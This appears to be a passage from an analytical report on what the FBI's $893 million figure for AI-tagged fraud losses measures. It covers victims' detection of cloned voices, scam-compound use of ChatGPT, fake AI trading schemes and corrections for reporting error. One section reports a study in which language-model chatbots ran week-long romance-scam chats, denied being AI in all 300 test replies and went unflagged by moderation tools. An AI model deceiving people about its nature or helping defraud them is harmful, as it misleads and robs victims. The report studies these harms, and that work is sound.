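The published figures are therefore consistent with victims recognising anywhere from 6% to 100% of AI use, even on the generous assumption that all 4,356 tags are right. Because some complaints mention AI when none was used, the true total could also be below $893 million. Narrowing the range of recognition rates requires evidence from outside the complaints, on how well people recognise AI and how often scammers use it.

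### What there is to notice

Victims can only notice what reaches them, and that depends on what the scammer uses AI for.

| Use of AI | What the victim receives | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a relative's voice | A phone call | Odd pacing or intonation, or the relative turning out to be safe |
| Faking a video or swapping faces | An advertisement or a short video call | Visual flaws, or a denial by the person shown |
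| Running a whole conversation | Text messages | Unusually broad knowledge or endless patience |
| Polishing or translating a worker's draft | Text messages | Usually nothing |
| Choosing whom to target | Nothing | Nothing |

The mass-generated conversations that the FBI describes are also hard to recognise because each complainant sees only one of them. A messaging platform might spot the pattern across thousands.

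### Cloned voices

Voice cloning is one of the easier uses of AI to test, since researchers can play people a recording and ask what they heard. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service from ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from only two short recordings each. The same company's platform had produced the fake call in President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home in January 2024.

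In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be AI. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so the listeners weren't saying "same" to everything.

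Another 300 listeners heard one recording at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones but also labelled 33% of the real recordings as AI, so some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. About one listener in five did no better than chance on the clones.

Listeners did better with longer recordings and unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted recordings and 77% for unscripted ones, although the researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of scripting and length. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the caller seems to be a grandchild who is crying and needs bail money immediately.

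*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to real fraud. Its 22 participants heard 16 recordings of the opening seconds of scam calls about a bank, taxes, a lottery or a prize. Two American men read half of them, and two commercial AI voices read the same words, including the "ums", for the other half. Participants labelled 37.5% of the recordings correctly. Most mistook six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI.

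A score that far below 50% is odd, because guessing would get about half right. Bhatti and colleagues also report that participants could barely tell the voices apart, which should likewise give a score of about 50%. The experiment used only two human speakers, so the result may depend mostly on how those two men read a script. The AI voices were also generic, so the experiment is more relevant to scammers posing as a bank employee than to those posing as the victim's daughter.

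The participants said they listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI voices could reproduce, and they were often fairly confident when they were wrong. A victim who is sure the caller was human has no reason to mention AI in a complaint.

Other experiments suggest that people are poor at recognising AI voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) found that listeners consistently tended to label voice clones as human. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but didn't make them better at recognising it. If public warnings work the same way, they could make people readier to suspect AI without making them better at recognising it. The IC3's count could then rise even if scammers cloned no more voices than before.

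### A week of messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice AI in a long text conversation. It studied romance-baiting, in which weeks of friendly messages lead up to a fake cryptocurrency investment.

The researchers asked volunteers, mostly from a university community, to spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two new contacts for seven days. The volunteers believed the study was about how people form relationships online. One contact was a person from the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on two commercial language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It made small typos, broke up long messages, waited before answering and went offline at night. Twenty-two of the 32 people who enrolled finished the study.

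On the last day, each contact asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform. About ten volunteers (46%) agreed when the program asked, and about four (18%) agreed when a human partner asked. The volunteers also gave the program higher trust ratings overall.

Some volunteers had doubts during the week, usually because their contact seemed to know so much. One asked whether the contact was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. Nearly everyone who had doubts concluded that the contact was human. In a separate test, the researchers gave three models similar instructions and asked each model five versions of "are you an AI?", 20 times per version. None of the 300 replies identified the model as an AI.

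After the week, the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one of their two contacts had been AI, and 20 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know the answer. The question was also much easier than the one a fraud victim faces, because the volunteers knew that exactly one contact was AI and could compare the two. Still, so many correct answers suggest that there were real clues, and that some victims could identify AI if prompted to think about it.

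The trial was small, the human partners were beginners, and the two contacts recommended different apps, so it is weak evidence that AI would outperform an experienced scammer. But 22 people, probably more familiar with the internet than many fraud victims, exchanged messages with a program for a week and learned that it was a program only when the researchers told them afterwards.

### What scam workers use out of sight

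Gressel and colleagues also asked scam workers about their use of AI. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking survivors whom the compounds had forced to message victims, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work.

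The workers mostly used AI to help them write. They pasted in rough drafts and asked for a certain tone, such as an upper-class professional's. They translated messages into languages they didn't speak well, including Arabic, Spanish and French. They also pasted in a victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, and asked for a reply. A person still chose what to send, so the victim received a fluent message that is very hard to tell from one the person wrote alone.

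Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described more automated methods, such as generating many versions of a "wrong number" text or having one worker run several chats at once. Nobody reported a scam in which AI did everything. According to the insiders, trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models, and senior staff took over to get the money. Staff also seem to have chosen the targets themselves. Workers collected details such as a person's occupation and investment experience, and the team decided whether to continue.

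The compounds also used AI in ways a victim could see. At least three-quarters of the interviewees described synthetic media, including face-swapping in short video calls meant to prove that the person in the photographs was real.

These interviews support the FBI's conclusion much better than the gap in losses does. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for about 84% of all investment losses in 2025, and the FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of it, using forced labour. If the compounds in the interviews are typical, a large share of the victims of this fraud read messages that ChatGPT had helped to write. Yet only 6% of investment complaints mention AI.

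The compounds may not be typical, though. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so some interviewees could have worked in the same place. The workers also described their habits, which can't be turned into a percentage of victims. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still write most messages without it, and many of the standard messages came from scripts the compound supplied. It's also impossible to tell from the interviews how much a corrected phrase or a translation contributed to the loss.

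Email scammers seem to use AI for similar polishing. According to Columbia Engineering, researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks studied real-world spam and found that attackers mainly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and left their strategies unchanged. Recipients have long treated bad spelling as a warning sign, so a well-written email is more likely to reassure them than to make them think of AI. This may be one reason so few BEC complaints have the AI tag.

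Automated filters may miss these scams too. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The tools flagged some conversations, but only for harmless lines, such as a joke about someone's awkwardness. They are built to find content such as threats and abuse, and the messages in the early weeks of a romance scam are friendly. Anyone counting these scams from the AI companies' side would have to look for something other than suspicious wording.

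### Why noticing AI isn't the same as reporting it

The percentages from the experiments can't be applied to IC3 complaints. People who were asked to spot AI in the listening tests knew it might be present, concentrated on a short recording and answered immediately. Barrington and colleagues expect people in real situations to pay less attention to the voice and to be easier to fool. A complainant may be writing weeks later, on a form that doesn't ask about AI, and may care mainly about getting the money back. Even someone who noticed a strange voice could easily leave it out.

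Unlike the listeners, a complainant knows that the call was a fraud. A father who finds out that his daughter was at work all afternoon can infer that someone cloned her voice, even if the imitation was perfect, though he may be wrong and the caller may have been a stranger crying on a bad line. A woman who finds out that her online boyfriend never existed can't infer that AI was used, because a human scammer could have invented him without it. Victims therefore probably report cloned voices more often than AI-written messages. But the experiments don't establish either rate, so it would be a mistake to use the 61% from the voice study to correct the FBI's count.

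For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026. Of these, 472 had lost money to a scam in 2025 or lived with someone who had. When asked about the costliest case in their household, 12% said the scam included AI or a deepfake, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Among IC3 complaints, 2.2% mention AI.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. The IC3's total includes many complaints with no loss, as well as data breaches and other matters that Gallup's definition of a scam leaves out. Some of Gallup's respondents were describing what happened to someone else in the household, and a yes-or-no question can encourage guesses. Gallup cautions that victims may find AI hard to detect, so the 12% measures how many people believed AI was involved. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if some victims suspect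 AI but don't think to mention it until asked.

### When the FBI identifies the AI itself

In July 2026, the FBI warned about scammers who impersonate the IC3. AI-generated videos on a social media platform showed a senior FBI leader urging people to file complaints, and promoted an imitation of the IC3's site. The fake site's short form asked for a name, contact details, the type of scam and the amount lost. It then gave a reference number and promised that someone would be in touch. The scammers could use these details to try to defraud people who had already lost money to a scam.

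In this case, the bureau says the videos were AI-generated. It doesn't explain how it knows, but it could ask its own official whether the recording was real, which members of the public couldn't do. The FBI advises them to look for distorted hands, wrong shadows and delays in the voice, but says AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify".

The same warning describes another version of the scheme, in which the victim threatens to report the scammers and then hears from a fake FBI agent on Facebook Messenger. The FBI doesn't mention AI when describing this version. The "agent" may have typed every message or had a chatbot write them, and an investigator who reads the messages may be no better able than the victim to tell which.

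The FBI's knowledge of the videos might not affect its AI count either. Someone who used the fake site and lost more money might later file a real complaint about "a website that looked like yours" without suspecting that the video was fake. Even if an analyst recognised the web address and connected it to the videos, the complaint would probably not get the AI tag.

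## Does $893 million measure what AI-assisted fraud cost?

The FBI's figure misses losses from victims who overlook the use of AI, but false mentions of AI inflate it, because each one adds the complaint's whole loss to the total. The best-documented false mentions involve fake AI investments, which US financial regulators have been warning about and bringing court cases over for several years.

### AI as bait

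An offender can profit from AI simply by claiming to have it. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, issued the alert *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud* jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and NASAA, the association of state and provincial securities regulators. NASAA (2024) published it in January 2024, before the FBI had an AI tag.

The alert describes unregistered platforms that advertise with lines like "Our proprietary AI trading system can't lose!" and promoters who spread false claims about a company's AI products to drive up the share price, then sell their own shares. It also covers cloned voices and fake videos, and warns investors against relying on a chatbot's advice. Someone who lost money in any of these ways could reasonably mention AI in a complaint to the IC3, but only the cloned voices and fake videos require the offender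 to use AI.

The CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, has also warned about trading bots. Promoters claim that AI-created algorithms win every trade or return tens of thousands of percent. In the agency's cases, customers who believed such claims lost tens of millions of dollars and, in one case, nearly 30,000 bitcoins, then worth about $1.7 billion. That loss is almost twice the total of all AI-tagged losses in 2025, so if the victims of one such scheme filed with the IC3, their losses could account for most of that year's AI total.

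In May 2026, the SEC (2026) accused a Texas man of raising about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, an average of about $82,000 each, partly by promising that AI bots would trade cryptocurrency for them. Securities Docket's *SEC Alleges Crypto Asset Fraud Scheme Involving "Proprietary AI-Based Trading Bots"* reports the SEC's allegations that the bots didn't work as described and that the man spent at least $6.2 million on himself. The SEC also alleges that he used about $5.5 million for Ponzi-like payments, in which some investors' money pays the supposed returns of others.

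In December 2025, the SEC sued three fake cryptocurrency platforms and four investment clubs, two of which were called AI Wealth and AI Investment Education Foundation (SEC, 2025). According to the complaint, the clubs recruited people through social media ads, won their trust on WhatsApp with "supposedly AI-generated investment tips", and sent them to the platforms, where no trading took place. Investors lost at least $14 million. A victim who named either of the two clubs with AI in their names on the IC3 form would mention AI without intending to.

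Fraudsters can also make promises about AI after the money is gone. In a 2023 case, the CFTC accused the operators of a currency-trading pool of fraudulently soliciting over $5 million. They allegedly lost more than $3 million of their customers' money in trading, then falsely assured the customers that AI-based trading could win it back. A complaint that described this promise would meet the FBI's definition.

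These are allegations, mostly about conduct before 2025, so they don't show how many of the 2025 complaints are similar. The offenders may also have used AI themselves. The joint alert mentions AI-made websites and marketing materials, and the clubs' "AI-generated" tips may have come from a chatbot. If a chatbot wrote the text on a fake AI trading site, a victim's complaint about the site is right to mention AI, even though the victim meant the trading AI that the site advertised.

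The use of AI as bait would help explain why investment complaints are much more likely than BEC complaints to have the AI tag. Investment scammers often advertise AI, whereas someone posing as a chief executive has no reason to mention it. Most AI-tagged losses also involve cryptocurrency, as both SEC cases did.

This makes the idea worth checking but doesn't prove it. The scam workers who said they used ChatGPT every day were also running cryptocurrency investment scams, so real AI use could produce the same pattern. The FBI doesn't say how many of the 4,356 AI-tagged investment complaints describe AI as the product for sale and how many describe it as the scammer's tool.

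### Mistaken suspicions and other mentions

Victims can also suspect AI when none was used. In the voice experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners labelled a third of the real recordings as AI, but they had been told to look for AI. No one knows how often real fraud victims make this mistake. They may be tempted to blame a deepfake because that is easier to tell their family than admitting they believed a stranger. They may also call any doctored celebrity endorsement a deepfake.

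Other complaints may be about an AI product. The FBI lists 609 AI-tagged complaints about non-payment or non-delivery, with losses of $3.7 million. These could include people who paid for an AI subscription and never got access. The 63 about copyright and counterfeiting could include an illustrator who believes an AI company trained its model on her drawings. Together, the two crime types account for only 1.5% of AI-tagged losses, so the total would barely change even if all of these complaints were false mentions. Mistakes about investment complaints matter far more, because those complaints account for most of the losses.

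A victim might ask a chatbot about a fake platform and get a reassuring answer. AI then contributed to the loss, but a complaint describing this would still contain a false mention if the offender didn't use AI.

### Three different losses

The FBI's $893 million figure covers losses in complaints that mention AI. Most people who quote it seem to want instead the losses from frauds in which the offender used AI, or the losses that would not have occurred without AI. Infosecurity Magazine's phrase "AI-enabled fraud" describes the first of these, while the word "costing" in the FBI announcement that HSToday republished seems to refer to the second.

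Three invented cases show how far apart these amounts can be:

| What happened | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Losses in frauds that used AI | Losses that would not have occurred without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake "AI trading bot" takes $40,000, and the offender used no AI | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| A scam worker takes $100,000 with messages that a chatbot polished but that would have worked anyway, and the victim doesn't notice | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
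| A cloned voice gets $9,000 from a father who would have hung up on a stranger, and he reports the clone | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | $49,000 | $109,000 | $9,000 |

In this case, the IC3 would report $49,000, which is less than half of the losses in frauds that used AI but more than five times the losses that AI caused.

Estimating the losses AI caused requires comparing actual losses with what the same offenders would have taken without it. AI could increase their takings by persuading more of the people they contact or by letting them contact more people. The romance-baiting trial by Gressel and colleagues gives a rough idea of the first effect. In it, 46% of volunteers installed the app for the AI program and 18% for a human partner. If real scams had the same success rates, about 60% of the program's successes would not have happened with a human in its place. But the trial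 was small and didn't use experienced scammers, and it doesn't show how many more people a scammer can contact with AI.

Fake AI investments are hard to classify even when all the facts are known. Someone who sells a nonexistent AI trading bot may use no AI in the scam. Public excitement about AI may help him sell it, but without that excitement he might make just as much by selling the same scheme as a "secret algorithm."

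### How to correct for both kinds of error

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Some sick people test negative and some healthy people test positive, so the share of positive results can be higher or lower than the share of people who are sick. Rogan and Gladen devised the standard correction, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in a few lines. For AI-tagged complaints, it needs four quantities:

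- A is the true share of complaints in which the offender used AI.
- t is the share of complaints with the AI tag.
- s is the share of AI cases that get the tag.
- f is the share of all other cases that get the tag.

The tagged complaints consist of correctly tagged AI cases and wrongly tagged other cases:

t = sA + f(1 − A)

Expanding the right-hand side gives t = f + (s − f)A. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by (s − f) gives the correction:

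A = (t − f) / (s − f)

For investment complaints, t is about 6%. Nobody knows s or f, so the values below are illustrative. The last column shows the share of the tagged group that is false mentions.

| AI cases that get the tag (s) | Other cases that get the tag (f) | True AI share (A) | False mentions among tagged complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 43% | 29% |
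| 50% | 3% | About 6% | 47% |
| 50% | 5% | 2% | 81% |

In the row with s at 50% and f at 3%, the offender used AI in 64 of 1,000 complaints, and 32 of those get the tag. Another 28 tags come from the 936 complaints in which the offender didn't use AI. The total is 60, or 6%. Nearly half of those tags are wrong, but the total is very close to the true share because the 28 wrong tags nearly offset the 32 AI-related complaints that didn't get the tag.

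Even an f of 3% can produce many false mentions when it applies to a large group. As long as AI cases are more likely than others to get the tag, t has to lie between f and s, so f can't be higher than 6% for investment complaints. At exactly 6%, the formula gives an AI share of zero. If s and f are equal, the tag is equally common in fraud with and without AI, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer.

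*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* points out that the correction needs unbiased estimates of accuracy "for the given application", so rates from an experiment can't be assumed to fill the gap. If we use the voice experiment's rates for clones and real voices (61% and 33%) as s and f, the formula puts the AI share of investment complaints at minus 96%, which is impossible.

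The formula also works for losses if s and f are shares of dollars lost. Investment complaints with the AI tag had losses of $632 million. If s is 10% and f is 0%, investment frauds that used AI led to losses of $6.3 billion. That total falls to about $790 million if s is 50% and f is 3%, and to about $440 million if s stays at 50% and f is 5%.

### Is $893 million a floor?

SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because it covers only the AI use that victims recognised and reported. The site also describes the $30 million in AI-tagged BEC losses as having a "confirmed" AI component. If every tagged complaint really were a confirmed case, the argument would work, since adding the missed cases could only raise the total. But the FBI requires only a reference to AI, so the losses in frauds that used AI are:

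$893 million − losses in false mentions + losses in missed cases

The $893 million is too high if false mentions of AI account for more money than missed cases. This happens when the share of the $893 million that really involved AI is smaller than the share of all AI-assisted fraud losses that were tagged. For example, if victims mention AI in cases that account for 10% of the losses from AI-assisted fraud, the figure is too high only if false mentions make up more than 90% of it. If victims mention AI in cases that account for half of those losses, the figure is too high if false mentions make up more than half of it.

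There is a good case that frauds that used AI cost victims at least $893 million. Losses in complaints without the AI tag came to about $20 billion. Even if none of the tagged frauds used AI, AI use in about 4.5% of those untagged losses would account for $893 million. For investment fraud alone, the equivalent share is about 8%.

If scam compounds used ChatGPT to help write the conversations behind even a tenth of the investment losses not tagged as AI-related, AI-assisted investment fraud would have cost victims more than $632 million. A tenth seems a low estimate, given how routinely the interviewed scam workers used ChatGPT.

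However, this argument depends on counting any use of AI, even to correct a sentence. A stricter definition, such as fraud with a cloned voice or a fake video, would exclude most of the writing help that victims can't see. The count would then miss fewer cases, but complaints about AI trading bots would still be false mentions, so the $893 million could easily be too high.

The $893 million is also an unreliable minimum for the losses that AI caused. If offenders used AI in investment frauds that cost $6.3 billion, but only a twentieth of those losses wouldn't have happened without it, AI would have caused about $316 million in investment losses. That is half of the investment losses tagged as AI-related. If half of the $6.3 billion wouldn't have been lost without AI, it would have caused more than $3 billion. Both are possible, and the FBI's tables can't narrow the range.

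### Comparing one year with the next

The FBI's report has no AI figures for earlier years, so it can't show whether AI-related losses rose. Total reported losses did rise, but they include fraud without an AI tag. Some press accounts still treat the AI figures as a trend. Government Technology's *The FBI Is Now Tracking AI Scams, and the Losses Are Huge*, a republished Dallas Morning News story, says that AI-related losses are a small share of the total but "the numbers are rising, according to the report". WMAR's *You’re on a hit list* has "AI fraud and theft surge" in its headline, though the article says the category is new.

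In *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*, Chowdhury (2026) presents the FBI's figures alongside an estimate from the broker-comparison site BrokerChooser that AI-related fraud grew by 1,210% and traditional fraud by 195%. Neither percentage comes from the FBI. Complaints to the IC3 rose by 17% in 2025, so the 195% must describe something else, and Chowdhury doesn't explain what BrokerChooser counted.

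The FBI will be able to make a comparison once it has AI figures for 2026, but a higher number could have several causes. Suppose that in 2025 offenders used AI in 20% of investment frauds, that 20% of those cases got the tag, and that 2.5% of the others did too. The tagged share would be 6%, as it actually was. In the example below, it rises to 8% the next year in three different ways:

| What changes | True AI share (A) | AI cases that get the tag (s) | Other cases that get the tag (f) | Tagged share (t) |
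|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Offenders use AI more | 31% | 20% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Victims notice and mention AI more | 20% | 30% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Analysts tag more loosely | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell which change happened. The changes would also overlap in practice, since public warnings or a longer list of search terms could raise both s and f.

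If s and f stayed the same, the tagged share t would at least move in the right direction, because it would change by (s − f) times any change in A. *From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulates ways of tracking an epidemic, notes that the Rogan-Gladen estimate is unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics". A medical laboratory can keep using the same test from week to week. The FBI can keep its definition and tagging method the same, but it has little control over what victims notice or choose to write.

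Offenders can also change the share of AI cases that victims notice by using AI differently. If they made fewer calls with cloned voices and had chatbots polish more messages, that share would fall. The count could then fall even as offenders used AI in more of their frauds.

The number of AI-tagged complaints also depends on how many complaints the FBI receives. Investment complaints rose from 47,919 in 2024 to 72,984 in 2025. If analysts had tagged 6% of them in both years, AI-tagged investment complaints would have risen by roughly half, from about 2,900 to 4,356, with no change in how often offenders used AI or how often victims mentioned it. The tagged share within each crime type is therefore a better basis for comparison than the headline count, although it has the same problems with s and f.

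## How many victims never report, and how sound are the loss figures?

The corrections in the previous section apply only to complaints the IC3 received, so they can't account for fraud that nobody reported to it. If a woman knows that a scammer cloned her son's voice but tells only her bank, her loss is missing from both the AI total and the overall total of $20.877 billion.

The count misses AI-assisted frauds that victims never report, as well as reported ones in which the AI went unnoticed. If victims reported 14% of AI-assisted frauds and 10% of those complaints were tagged as AI-related, the count would include 1.4% of the frauds. Both percentages are illustrative, since neither is known for AI-assisted fraud.

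### Why victims don't report

Many victims are ashamed. In Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), reporters from the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE describe a widower, Simon, who lost $800,000 to a fake online girlfriend and is too ashamed to tell most of his family. He said he tried to report the crime to his local police and the FBI, but nothing came of it, and the police told him to "kiss that money goodbye". Many of the 58 online scam victims the reporters interviewed had been ridiculed by friends and family or dismissed by the police. The FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often stop young victims of sextortion from reporting it.

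Other victims don't know where to report. GAO found eight federal agencies that receive scam complaints and handle them differently. The Federal Reserve, for example, refers internet fraud complaints to the IC3, while the Secret Service takes reports at its local field offices but has no formal system for scam complaints. Whether a report reaches the IC3 can therefore depend on which agency the victim contacts.

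*The Scam Economy* (2026), a Consumer Federation of America report that attempts to estimate the true cost of online crime, cites a 2025 Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey of US scam victims. In the survey, 82% said they had reported the scam to a payment provider and 74% to the platform where it took place, but only about 10% had told law enforcement. It makes sense to tell the bank first, because it may be able to return the money. A victim who gets a refund, or who lost only $40 to a fake shop, has little reason to fill in the IC3's seven-step form as well.

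Some victims never discover the fraud. Most of the people the FBI warned through Operation Level Up had not known they were being defrauded. Donors to a fake charity may never find out, because they expect nothing in return. This may be one reason the IC3 received only 662 complaints about charity fraud in 2025.

### How often victims report

Surveys give very different reporting rates. The last column below shows the IC3's $20.877 billion in reported losses divided by each rate, assuming the share of dollars reported is the same as the share of frauds reported.

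| Survey | Victims | Whom they told | Share who reported | Implied total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017 | Financial fraud | Police | 14% | $149 billion |
| FTC-sponsored surveys, 2005 to 2017 | Mass-market consumer fraud | A government agency or the Better Business Bureau | About 5% | $418 billion |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | Online and offline scams | Law enforcement | About 10% | $209 billion |
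| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Online scams or attacks in which the person lost money | Law enforcement | 26% | $80 billion |

The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission. The 5% figure comes from a study by the economist Keith Anderson, which GAO cites. The Consumer Federation of America reports the other three figures.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the Justice Department, surveyed by far the largest sample, 51,200 adults, but did so in 2017. Its reporting figure also includes victims who told only their local police, whose reports may never reach the IC3. The share of victims who file with the IC3 is therefore probably lower than the share who go to the police. In 2018, the IC3's unit chief, Donna Gregory, estimated that its complaints represented 10 to 12 percent of victims.

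Pew's question is better suited to estimating losses because it covers only people who lost money, who have more reason to report than someone who noticed the scam in time. But Pew's figure is a share of people, not of dollars. If people who lose $300,000 report more often than people who lose $300, victims report a larger share of the dollars than of the frauds, and that by itself makes all four totals in the table too high.

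### Where the national estimates come from

The 2026 estimate of about $150 billion comes from a July update by the Consumer Federation of America, which multiplied the IC3's 2025 total by 7.1 (1 divided by the 14% reporting rate) and got $148.2 billion. The IC3 total is new, but the multiplier still depends on the 2017 survey.

In its original report in March, the federation used the same method to estimate 2024 losses at $119 billion. It described the estimate as covering only people in the United States, although the IC3's total includes complaints from abroad. The update has the same problem. Its table for the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which leaves out foreign complaints, adds up to $134 billion.

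In March, the Consumer Federation of America also called its estimate a floor, because most of the other studies it considered found lower reporting rates. But it acknowledged that victims with larger losses may report more often, and that it had no reliable figure for the share of dollars reported. Using Pew's 26% reporting rate would reduce the federation's 2025 estimate from $148.2 billion to about $80 billion. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's own estimate of US scam losses was lower still, at $64.8 billion, partly because it capped extreme losses. The federation's figure is better understood as one result from a wide range than as a floor.

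The FTC starts from the fraud losses in its own database. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, the agency estimated that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, roughly 15 times the $12.8 billion or so that people reported. The ratio was the same for 2022, when the FTC estimated $137.4 billion from $9 billion in reports. The high estimate implies that people reported about 6.5% of lost dollars, which is close to the 5% of victims who reported in Anderson's study.

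People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (2026) gives the low end of that range as $13.5 billion. For 2024, when reported losses were $2.4 billion, the range was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion.

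The top of the 2024 range is 34 times the reported losses, more than double the ratio of 15.3 for all ages. The difference seems to come from reports that don't give the consumer's age. According to the FTC (2025), only about 45% of that year's fraud reports included it, so many older people's losses were not in the $2.4 billion. Dividing 15.3 by 0.45 gives exactly 34. If the FTC made the same correction at the bottom of the range, it assumed for its low estimate that about half of lost dollars were reported.

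The range is so wide because a few people lose most of the money. Only 6% of older victims who reported to the FTC in 2025 had lost $100,000 or more, but they accounted for 70% of the reported losses, or about $2.1 billion. If everyone with a loss that large reported it, the full amount for such losses would be $2.1 billion. If they reported only 6.5% of those dollars, it would be about $32 billion, even before correcting for missing ages. The FTC acknowledges, in a passage Novak quotes, that "the scale of underreporting, particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

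The estimate of "upwards of $500 billion annually" is harder to trace. It comes from the headline of the Fortune article, but the passage on the size of the scam industry uses the FTC's figures of $15.9 billion in reported losses for 2025 and an estimated total of close to $200 billion for 2024. That passage begins with the global industry, so the $500 billion may be a worldwide figure. It could also come from dividing the IC3's total by a 4% reporting rate, one of several low rates that the Consumer Federation of America mentions, which gives $522 billion. Both explanations are guesses, and without a study behind it, the number isn't usable as an estimate of US losses.

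### Why a general multiplier doesn't work for AI

The Consumer Federation of America also multiplied the AI-tagged losses by 7.1 and estimated that "AI-enabled crime" had a true cost of $6.3 billion. (This happens to match an illustrative figure for investment fraud in the previous section, but the two calculations have nothing to do with each other.)

Even if the multiplier were right for internet crime as a whole, it would be wrong for AI, because AI-tagged complaints involve a different mix of crimes. Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-tagged losses but 41% of all losses. In the invented example below, victims report half of the money they lose to investment fraud but a twentieth of what they lose to fake online shops.

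| | Investment fraud | Fake shops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual losses | $160 million | $400 million | $560 million |
| Share of losses reported | 50% | 5% | 18% |
| Reported losses | $80 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Reported losses in complaints that mention AI | $19 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| The same losses, corrected for non-reporting | $38 million | $20 million | $58 million |

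Across both frauds, actual losses are 5.6 times reported losses. Multiplying the $20 million in AI-related complaints by 5.6 gives $112 million, almost twice the correct figure of $58 million. The result can also be too low. If $5 million of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud and $15 million from fake shops, the correct figure would be $310 million, but the multiplier would still give $112 million.

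Nobody knows the reporting rates for each type of fraud, so it is unclear which way the error goes for the $893 million. A survey of individual adults is a particularly poor guide to reporting of business email compromise (BEC), since many of the victims are companies. A company that acts quickly may get a wire transfer frozen through the IC3, which gives it a good reason to report the fraud. Yet the federation applies the same multiplier of 7.1 to BEC losses and gets $21.6 billion.

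Older adults also tend to lose more money and are less likely to report scams, according to GAO. This probably matters less for the AI figure, because people aged 60 and over account for 39% of AI-tagged losses and 37% of all losses.

Noticing AI could change whether someone reports a fraud. A man who realises that a scammer cloned his daughter's voice may be less embarrassed to report it than one who believed an ordinary stranger, but he may also decide that the police have no chance of finding the caller. The surveys' reporting rates don't separate victims who noticed AI from those who didn't. If noticing it makes people more likely to report, AI-tagged losses would need a smaller multiplier than losses in general, and frauds with unnoticed AI would make up an even smaller share of complaints.

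A multiplier also doesn't correct for false mentions. If a complaint about a fake AI trading bot wrongly adds $40,000 to the AI total, multiplying by 7.1 raises the error to $284,000.

### What the recorded dollars include

Complainants supply the loss figures, and IC3 analysts adjust them where they see reason to. The right amount can be unclear even when the complainant is honest. Someone who sent $50,000 to a fake investment platform and watched the balance grow to $200,000 may feel they lost $200,000. One victim, Simon, lost $800,000 to a scammer and also owed tens of thousands of dollars in extra taxes on money he had withdrawn. The FBI normally leaves such secondary costs out of its ransomware figures but gives no rule for other frauds.

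It's also unclear whether the loss figures include money that was later recovered. In August 2025, home buyers wired over $449,000 to someone posing as their attorneys. After they filed a complaint, the IC3 asked the receiving bank to freeze the account, and the whole amount was still there. The FBI doesn't say in its notes on the data whether the adjusted loss in such a case is $449,000 or zero. The $679 million that banks froze in 2025 at the IC3's request equals about 3% of all reported losses, so including or excluding it wouldn't change the overall total much, but it could have a larger effect on the figure for business email compromise (BEC).

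Some losses are missing from complaints that the IC3 did receive. The FBI says that some organisations hit by ransomware give no amount, which makes the ransomware total of $32 million "artificially low". Duplicate complaints inflate totals if analysts don't recognise that, for example, a victim and her son have reported the same loss.

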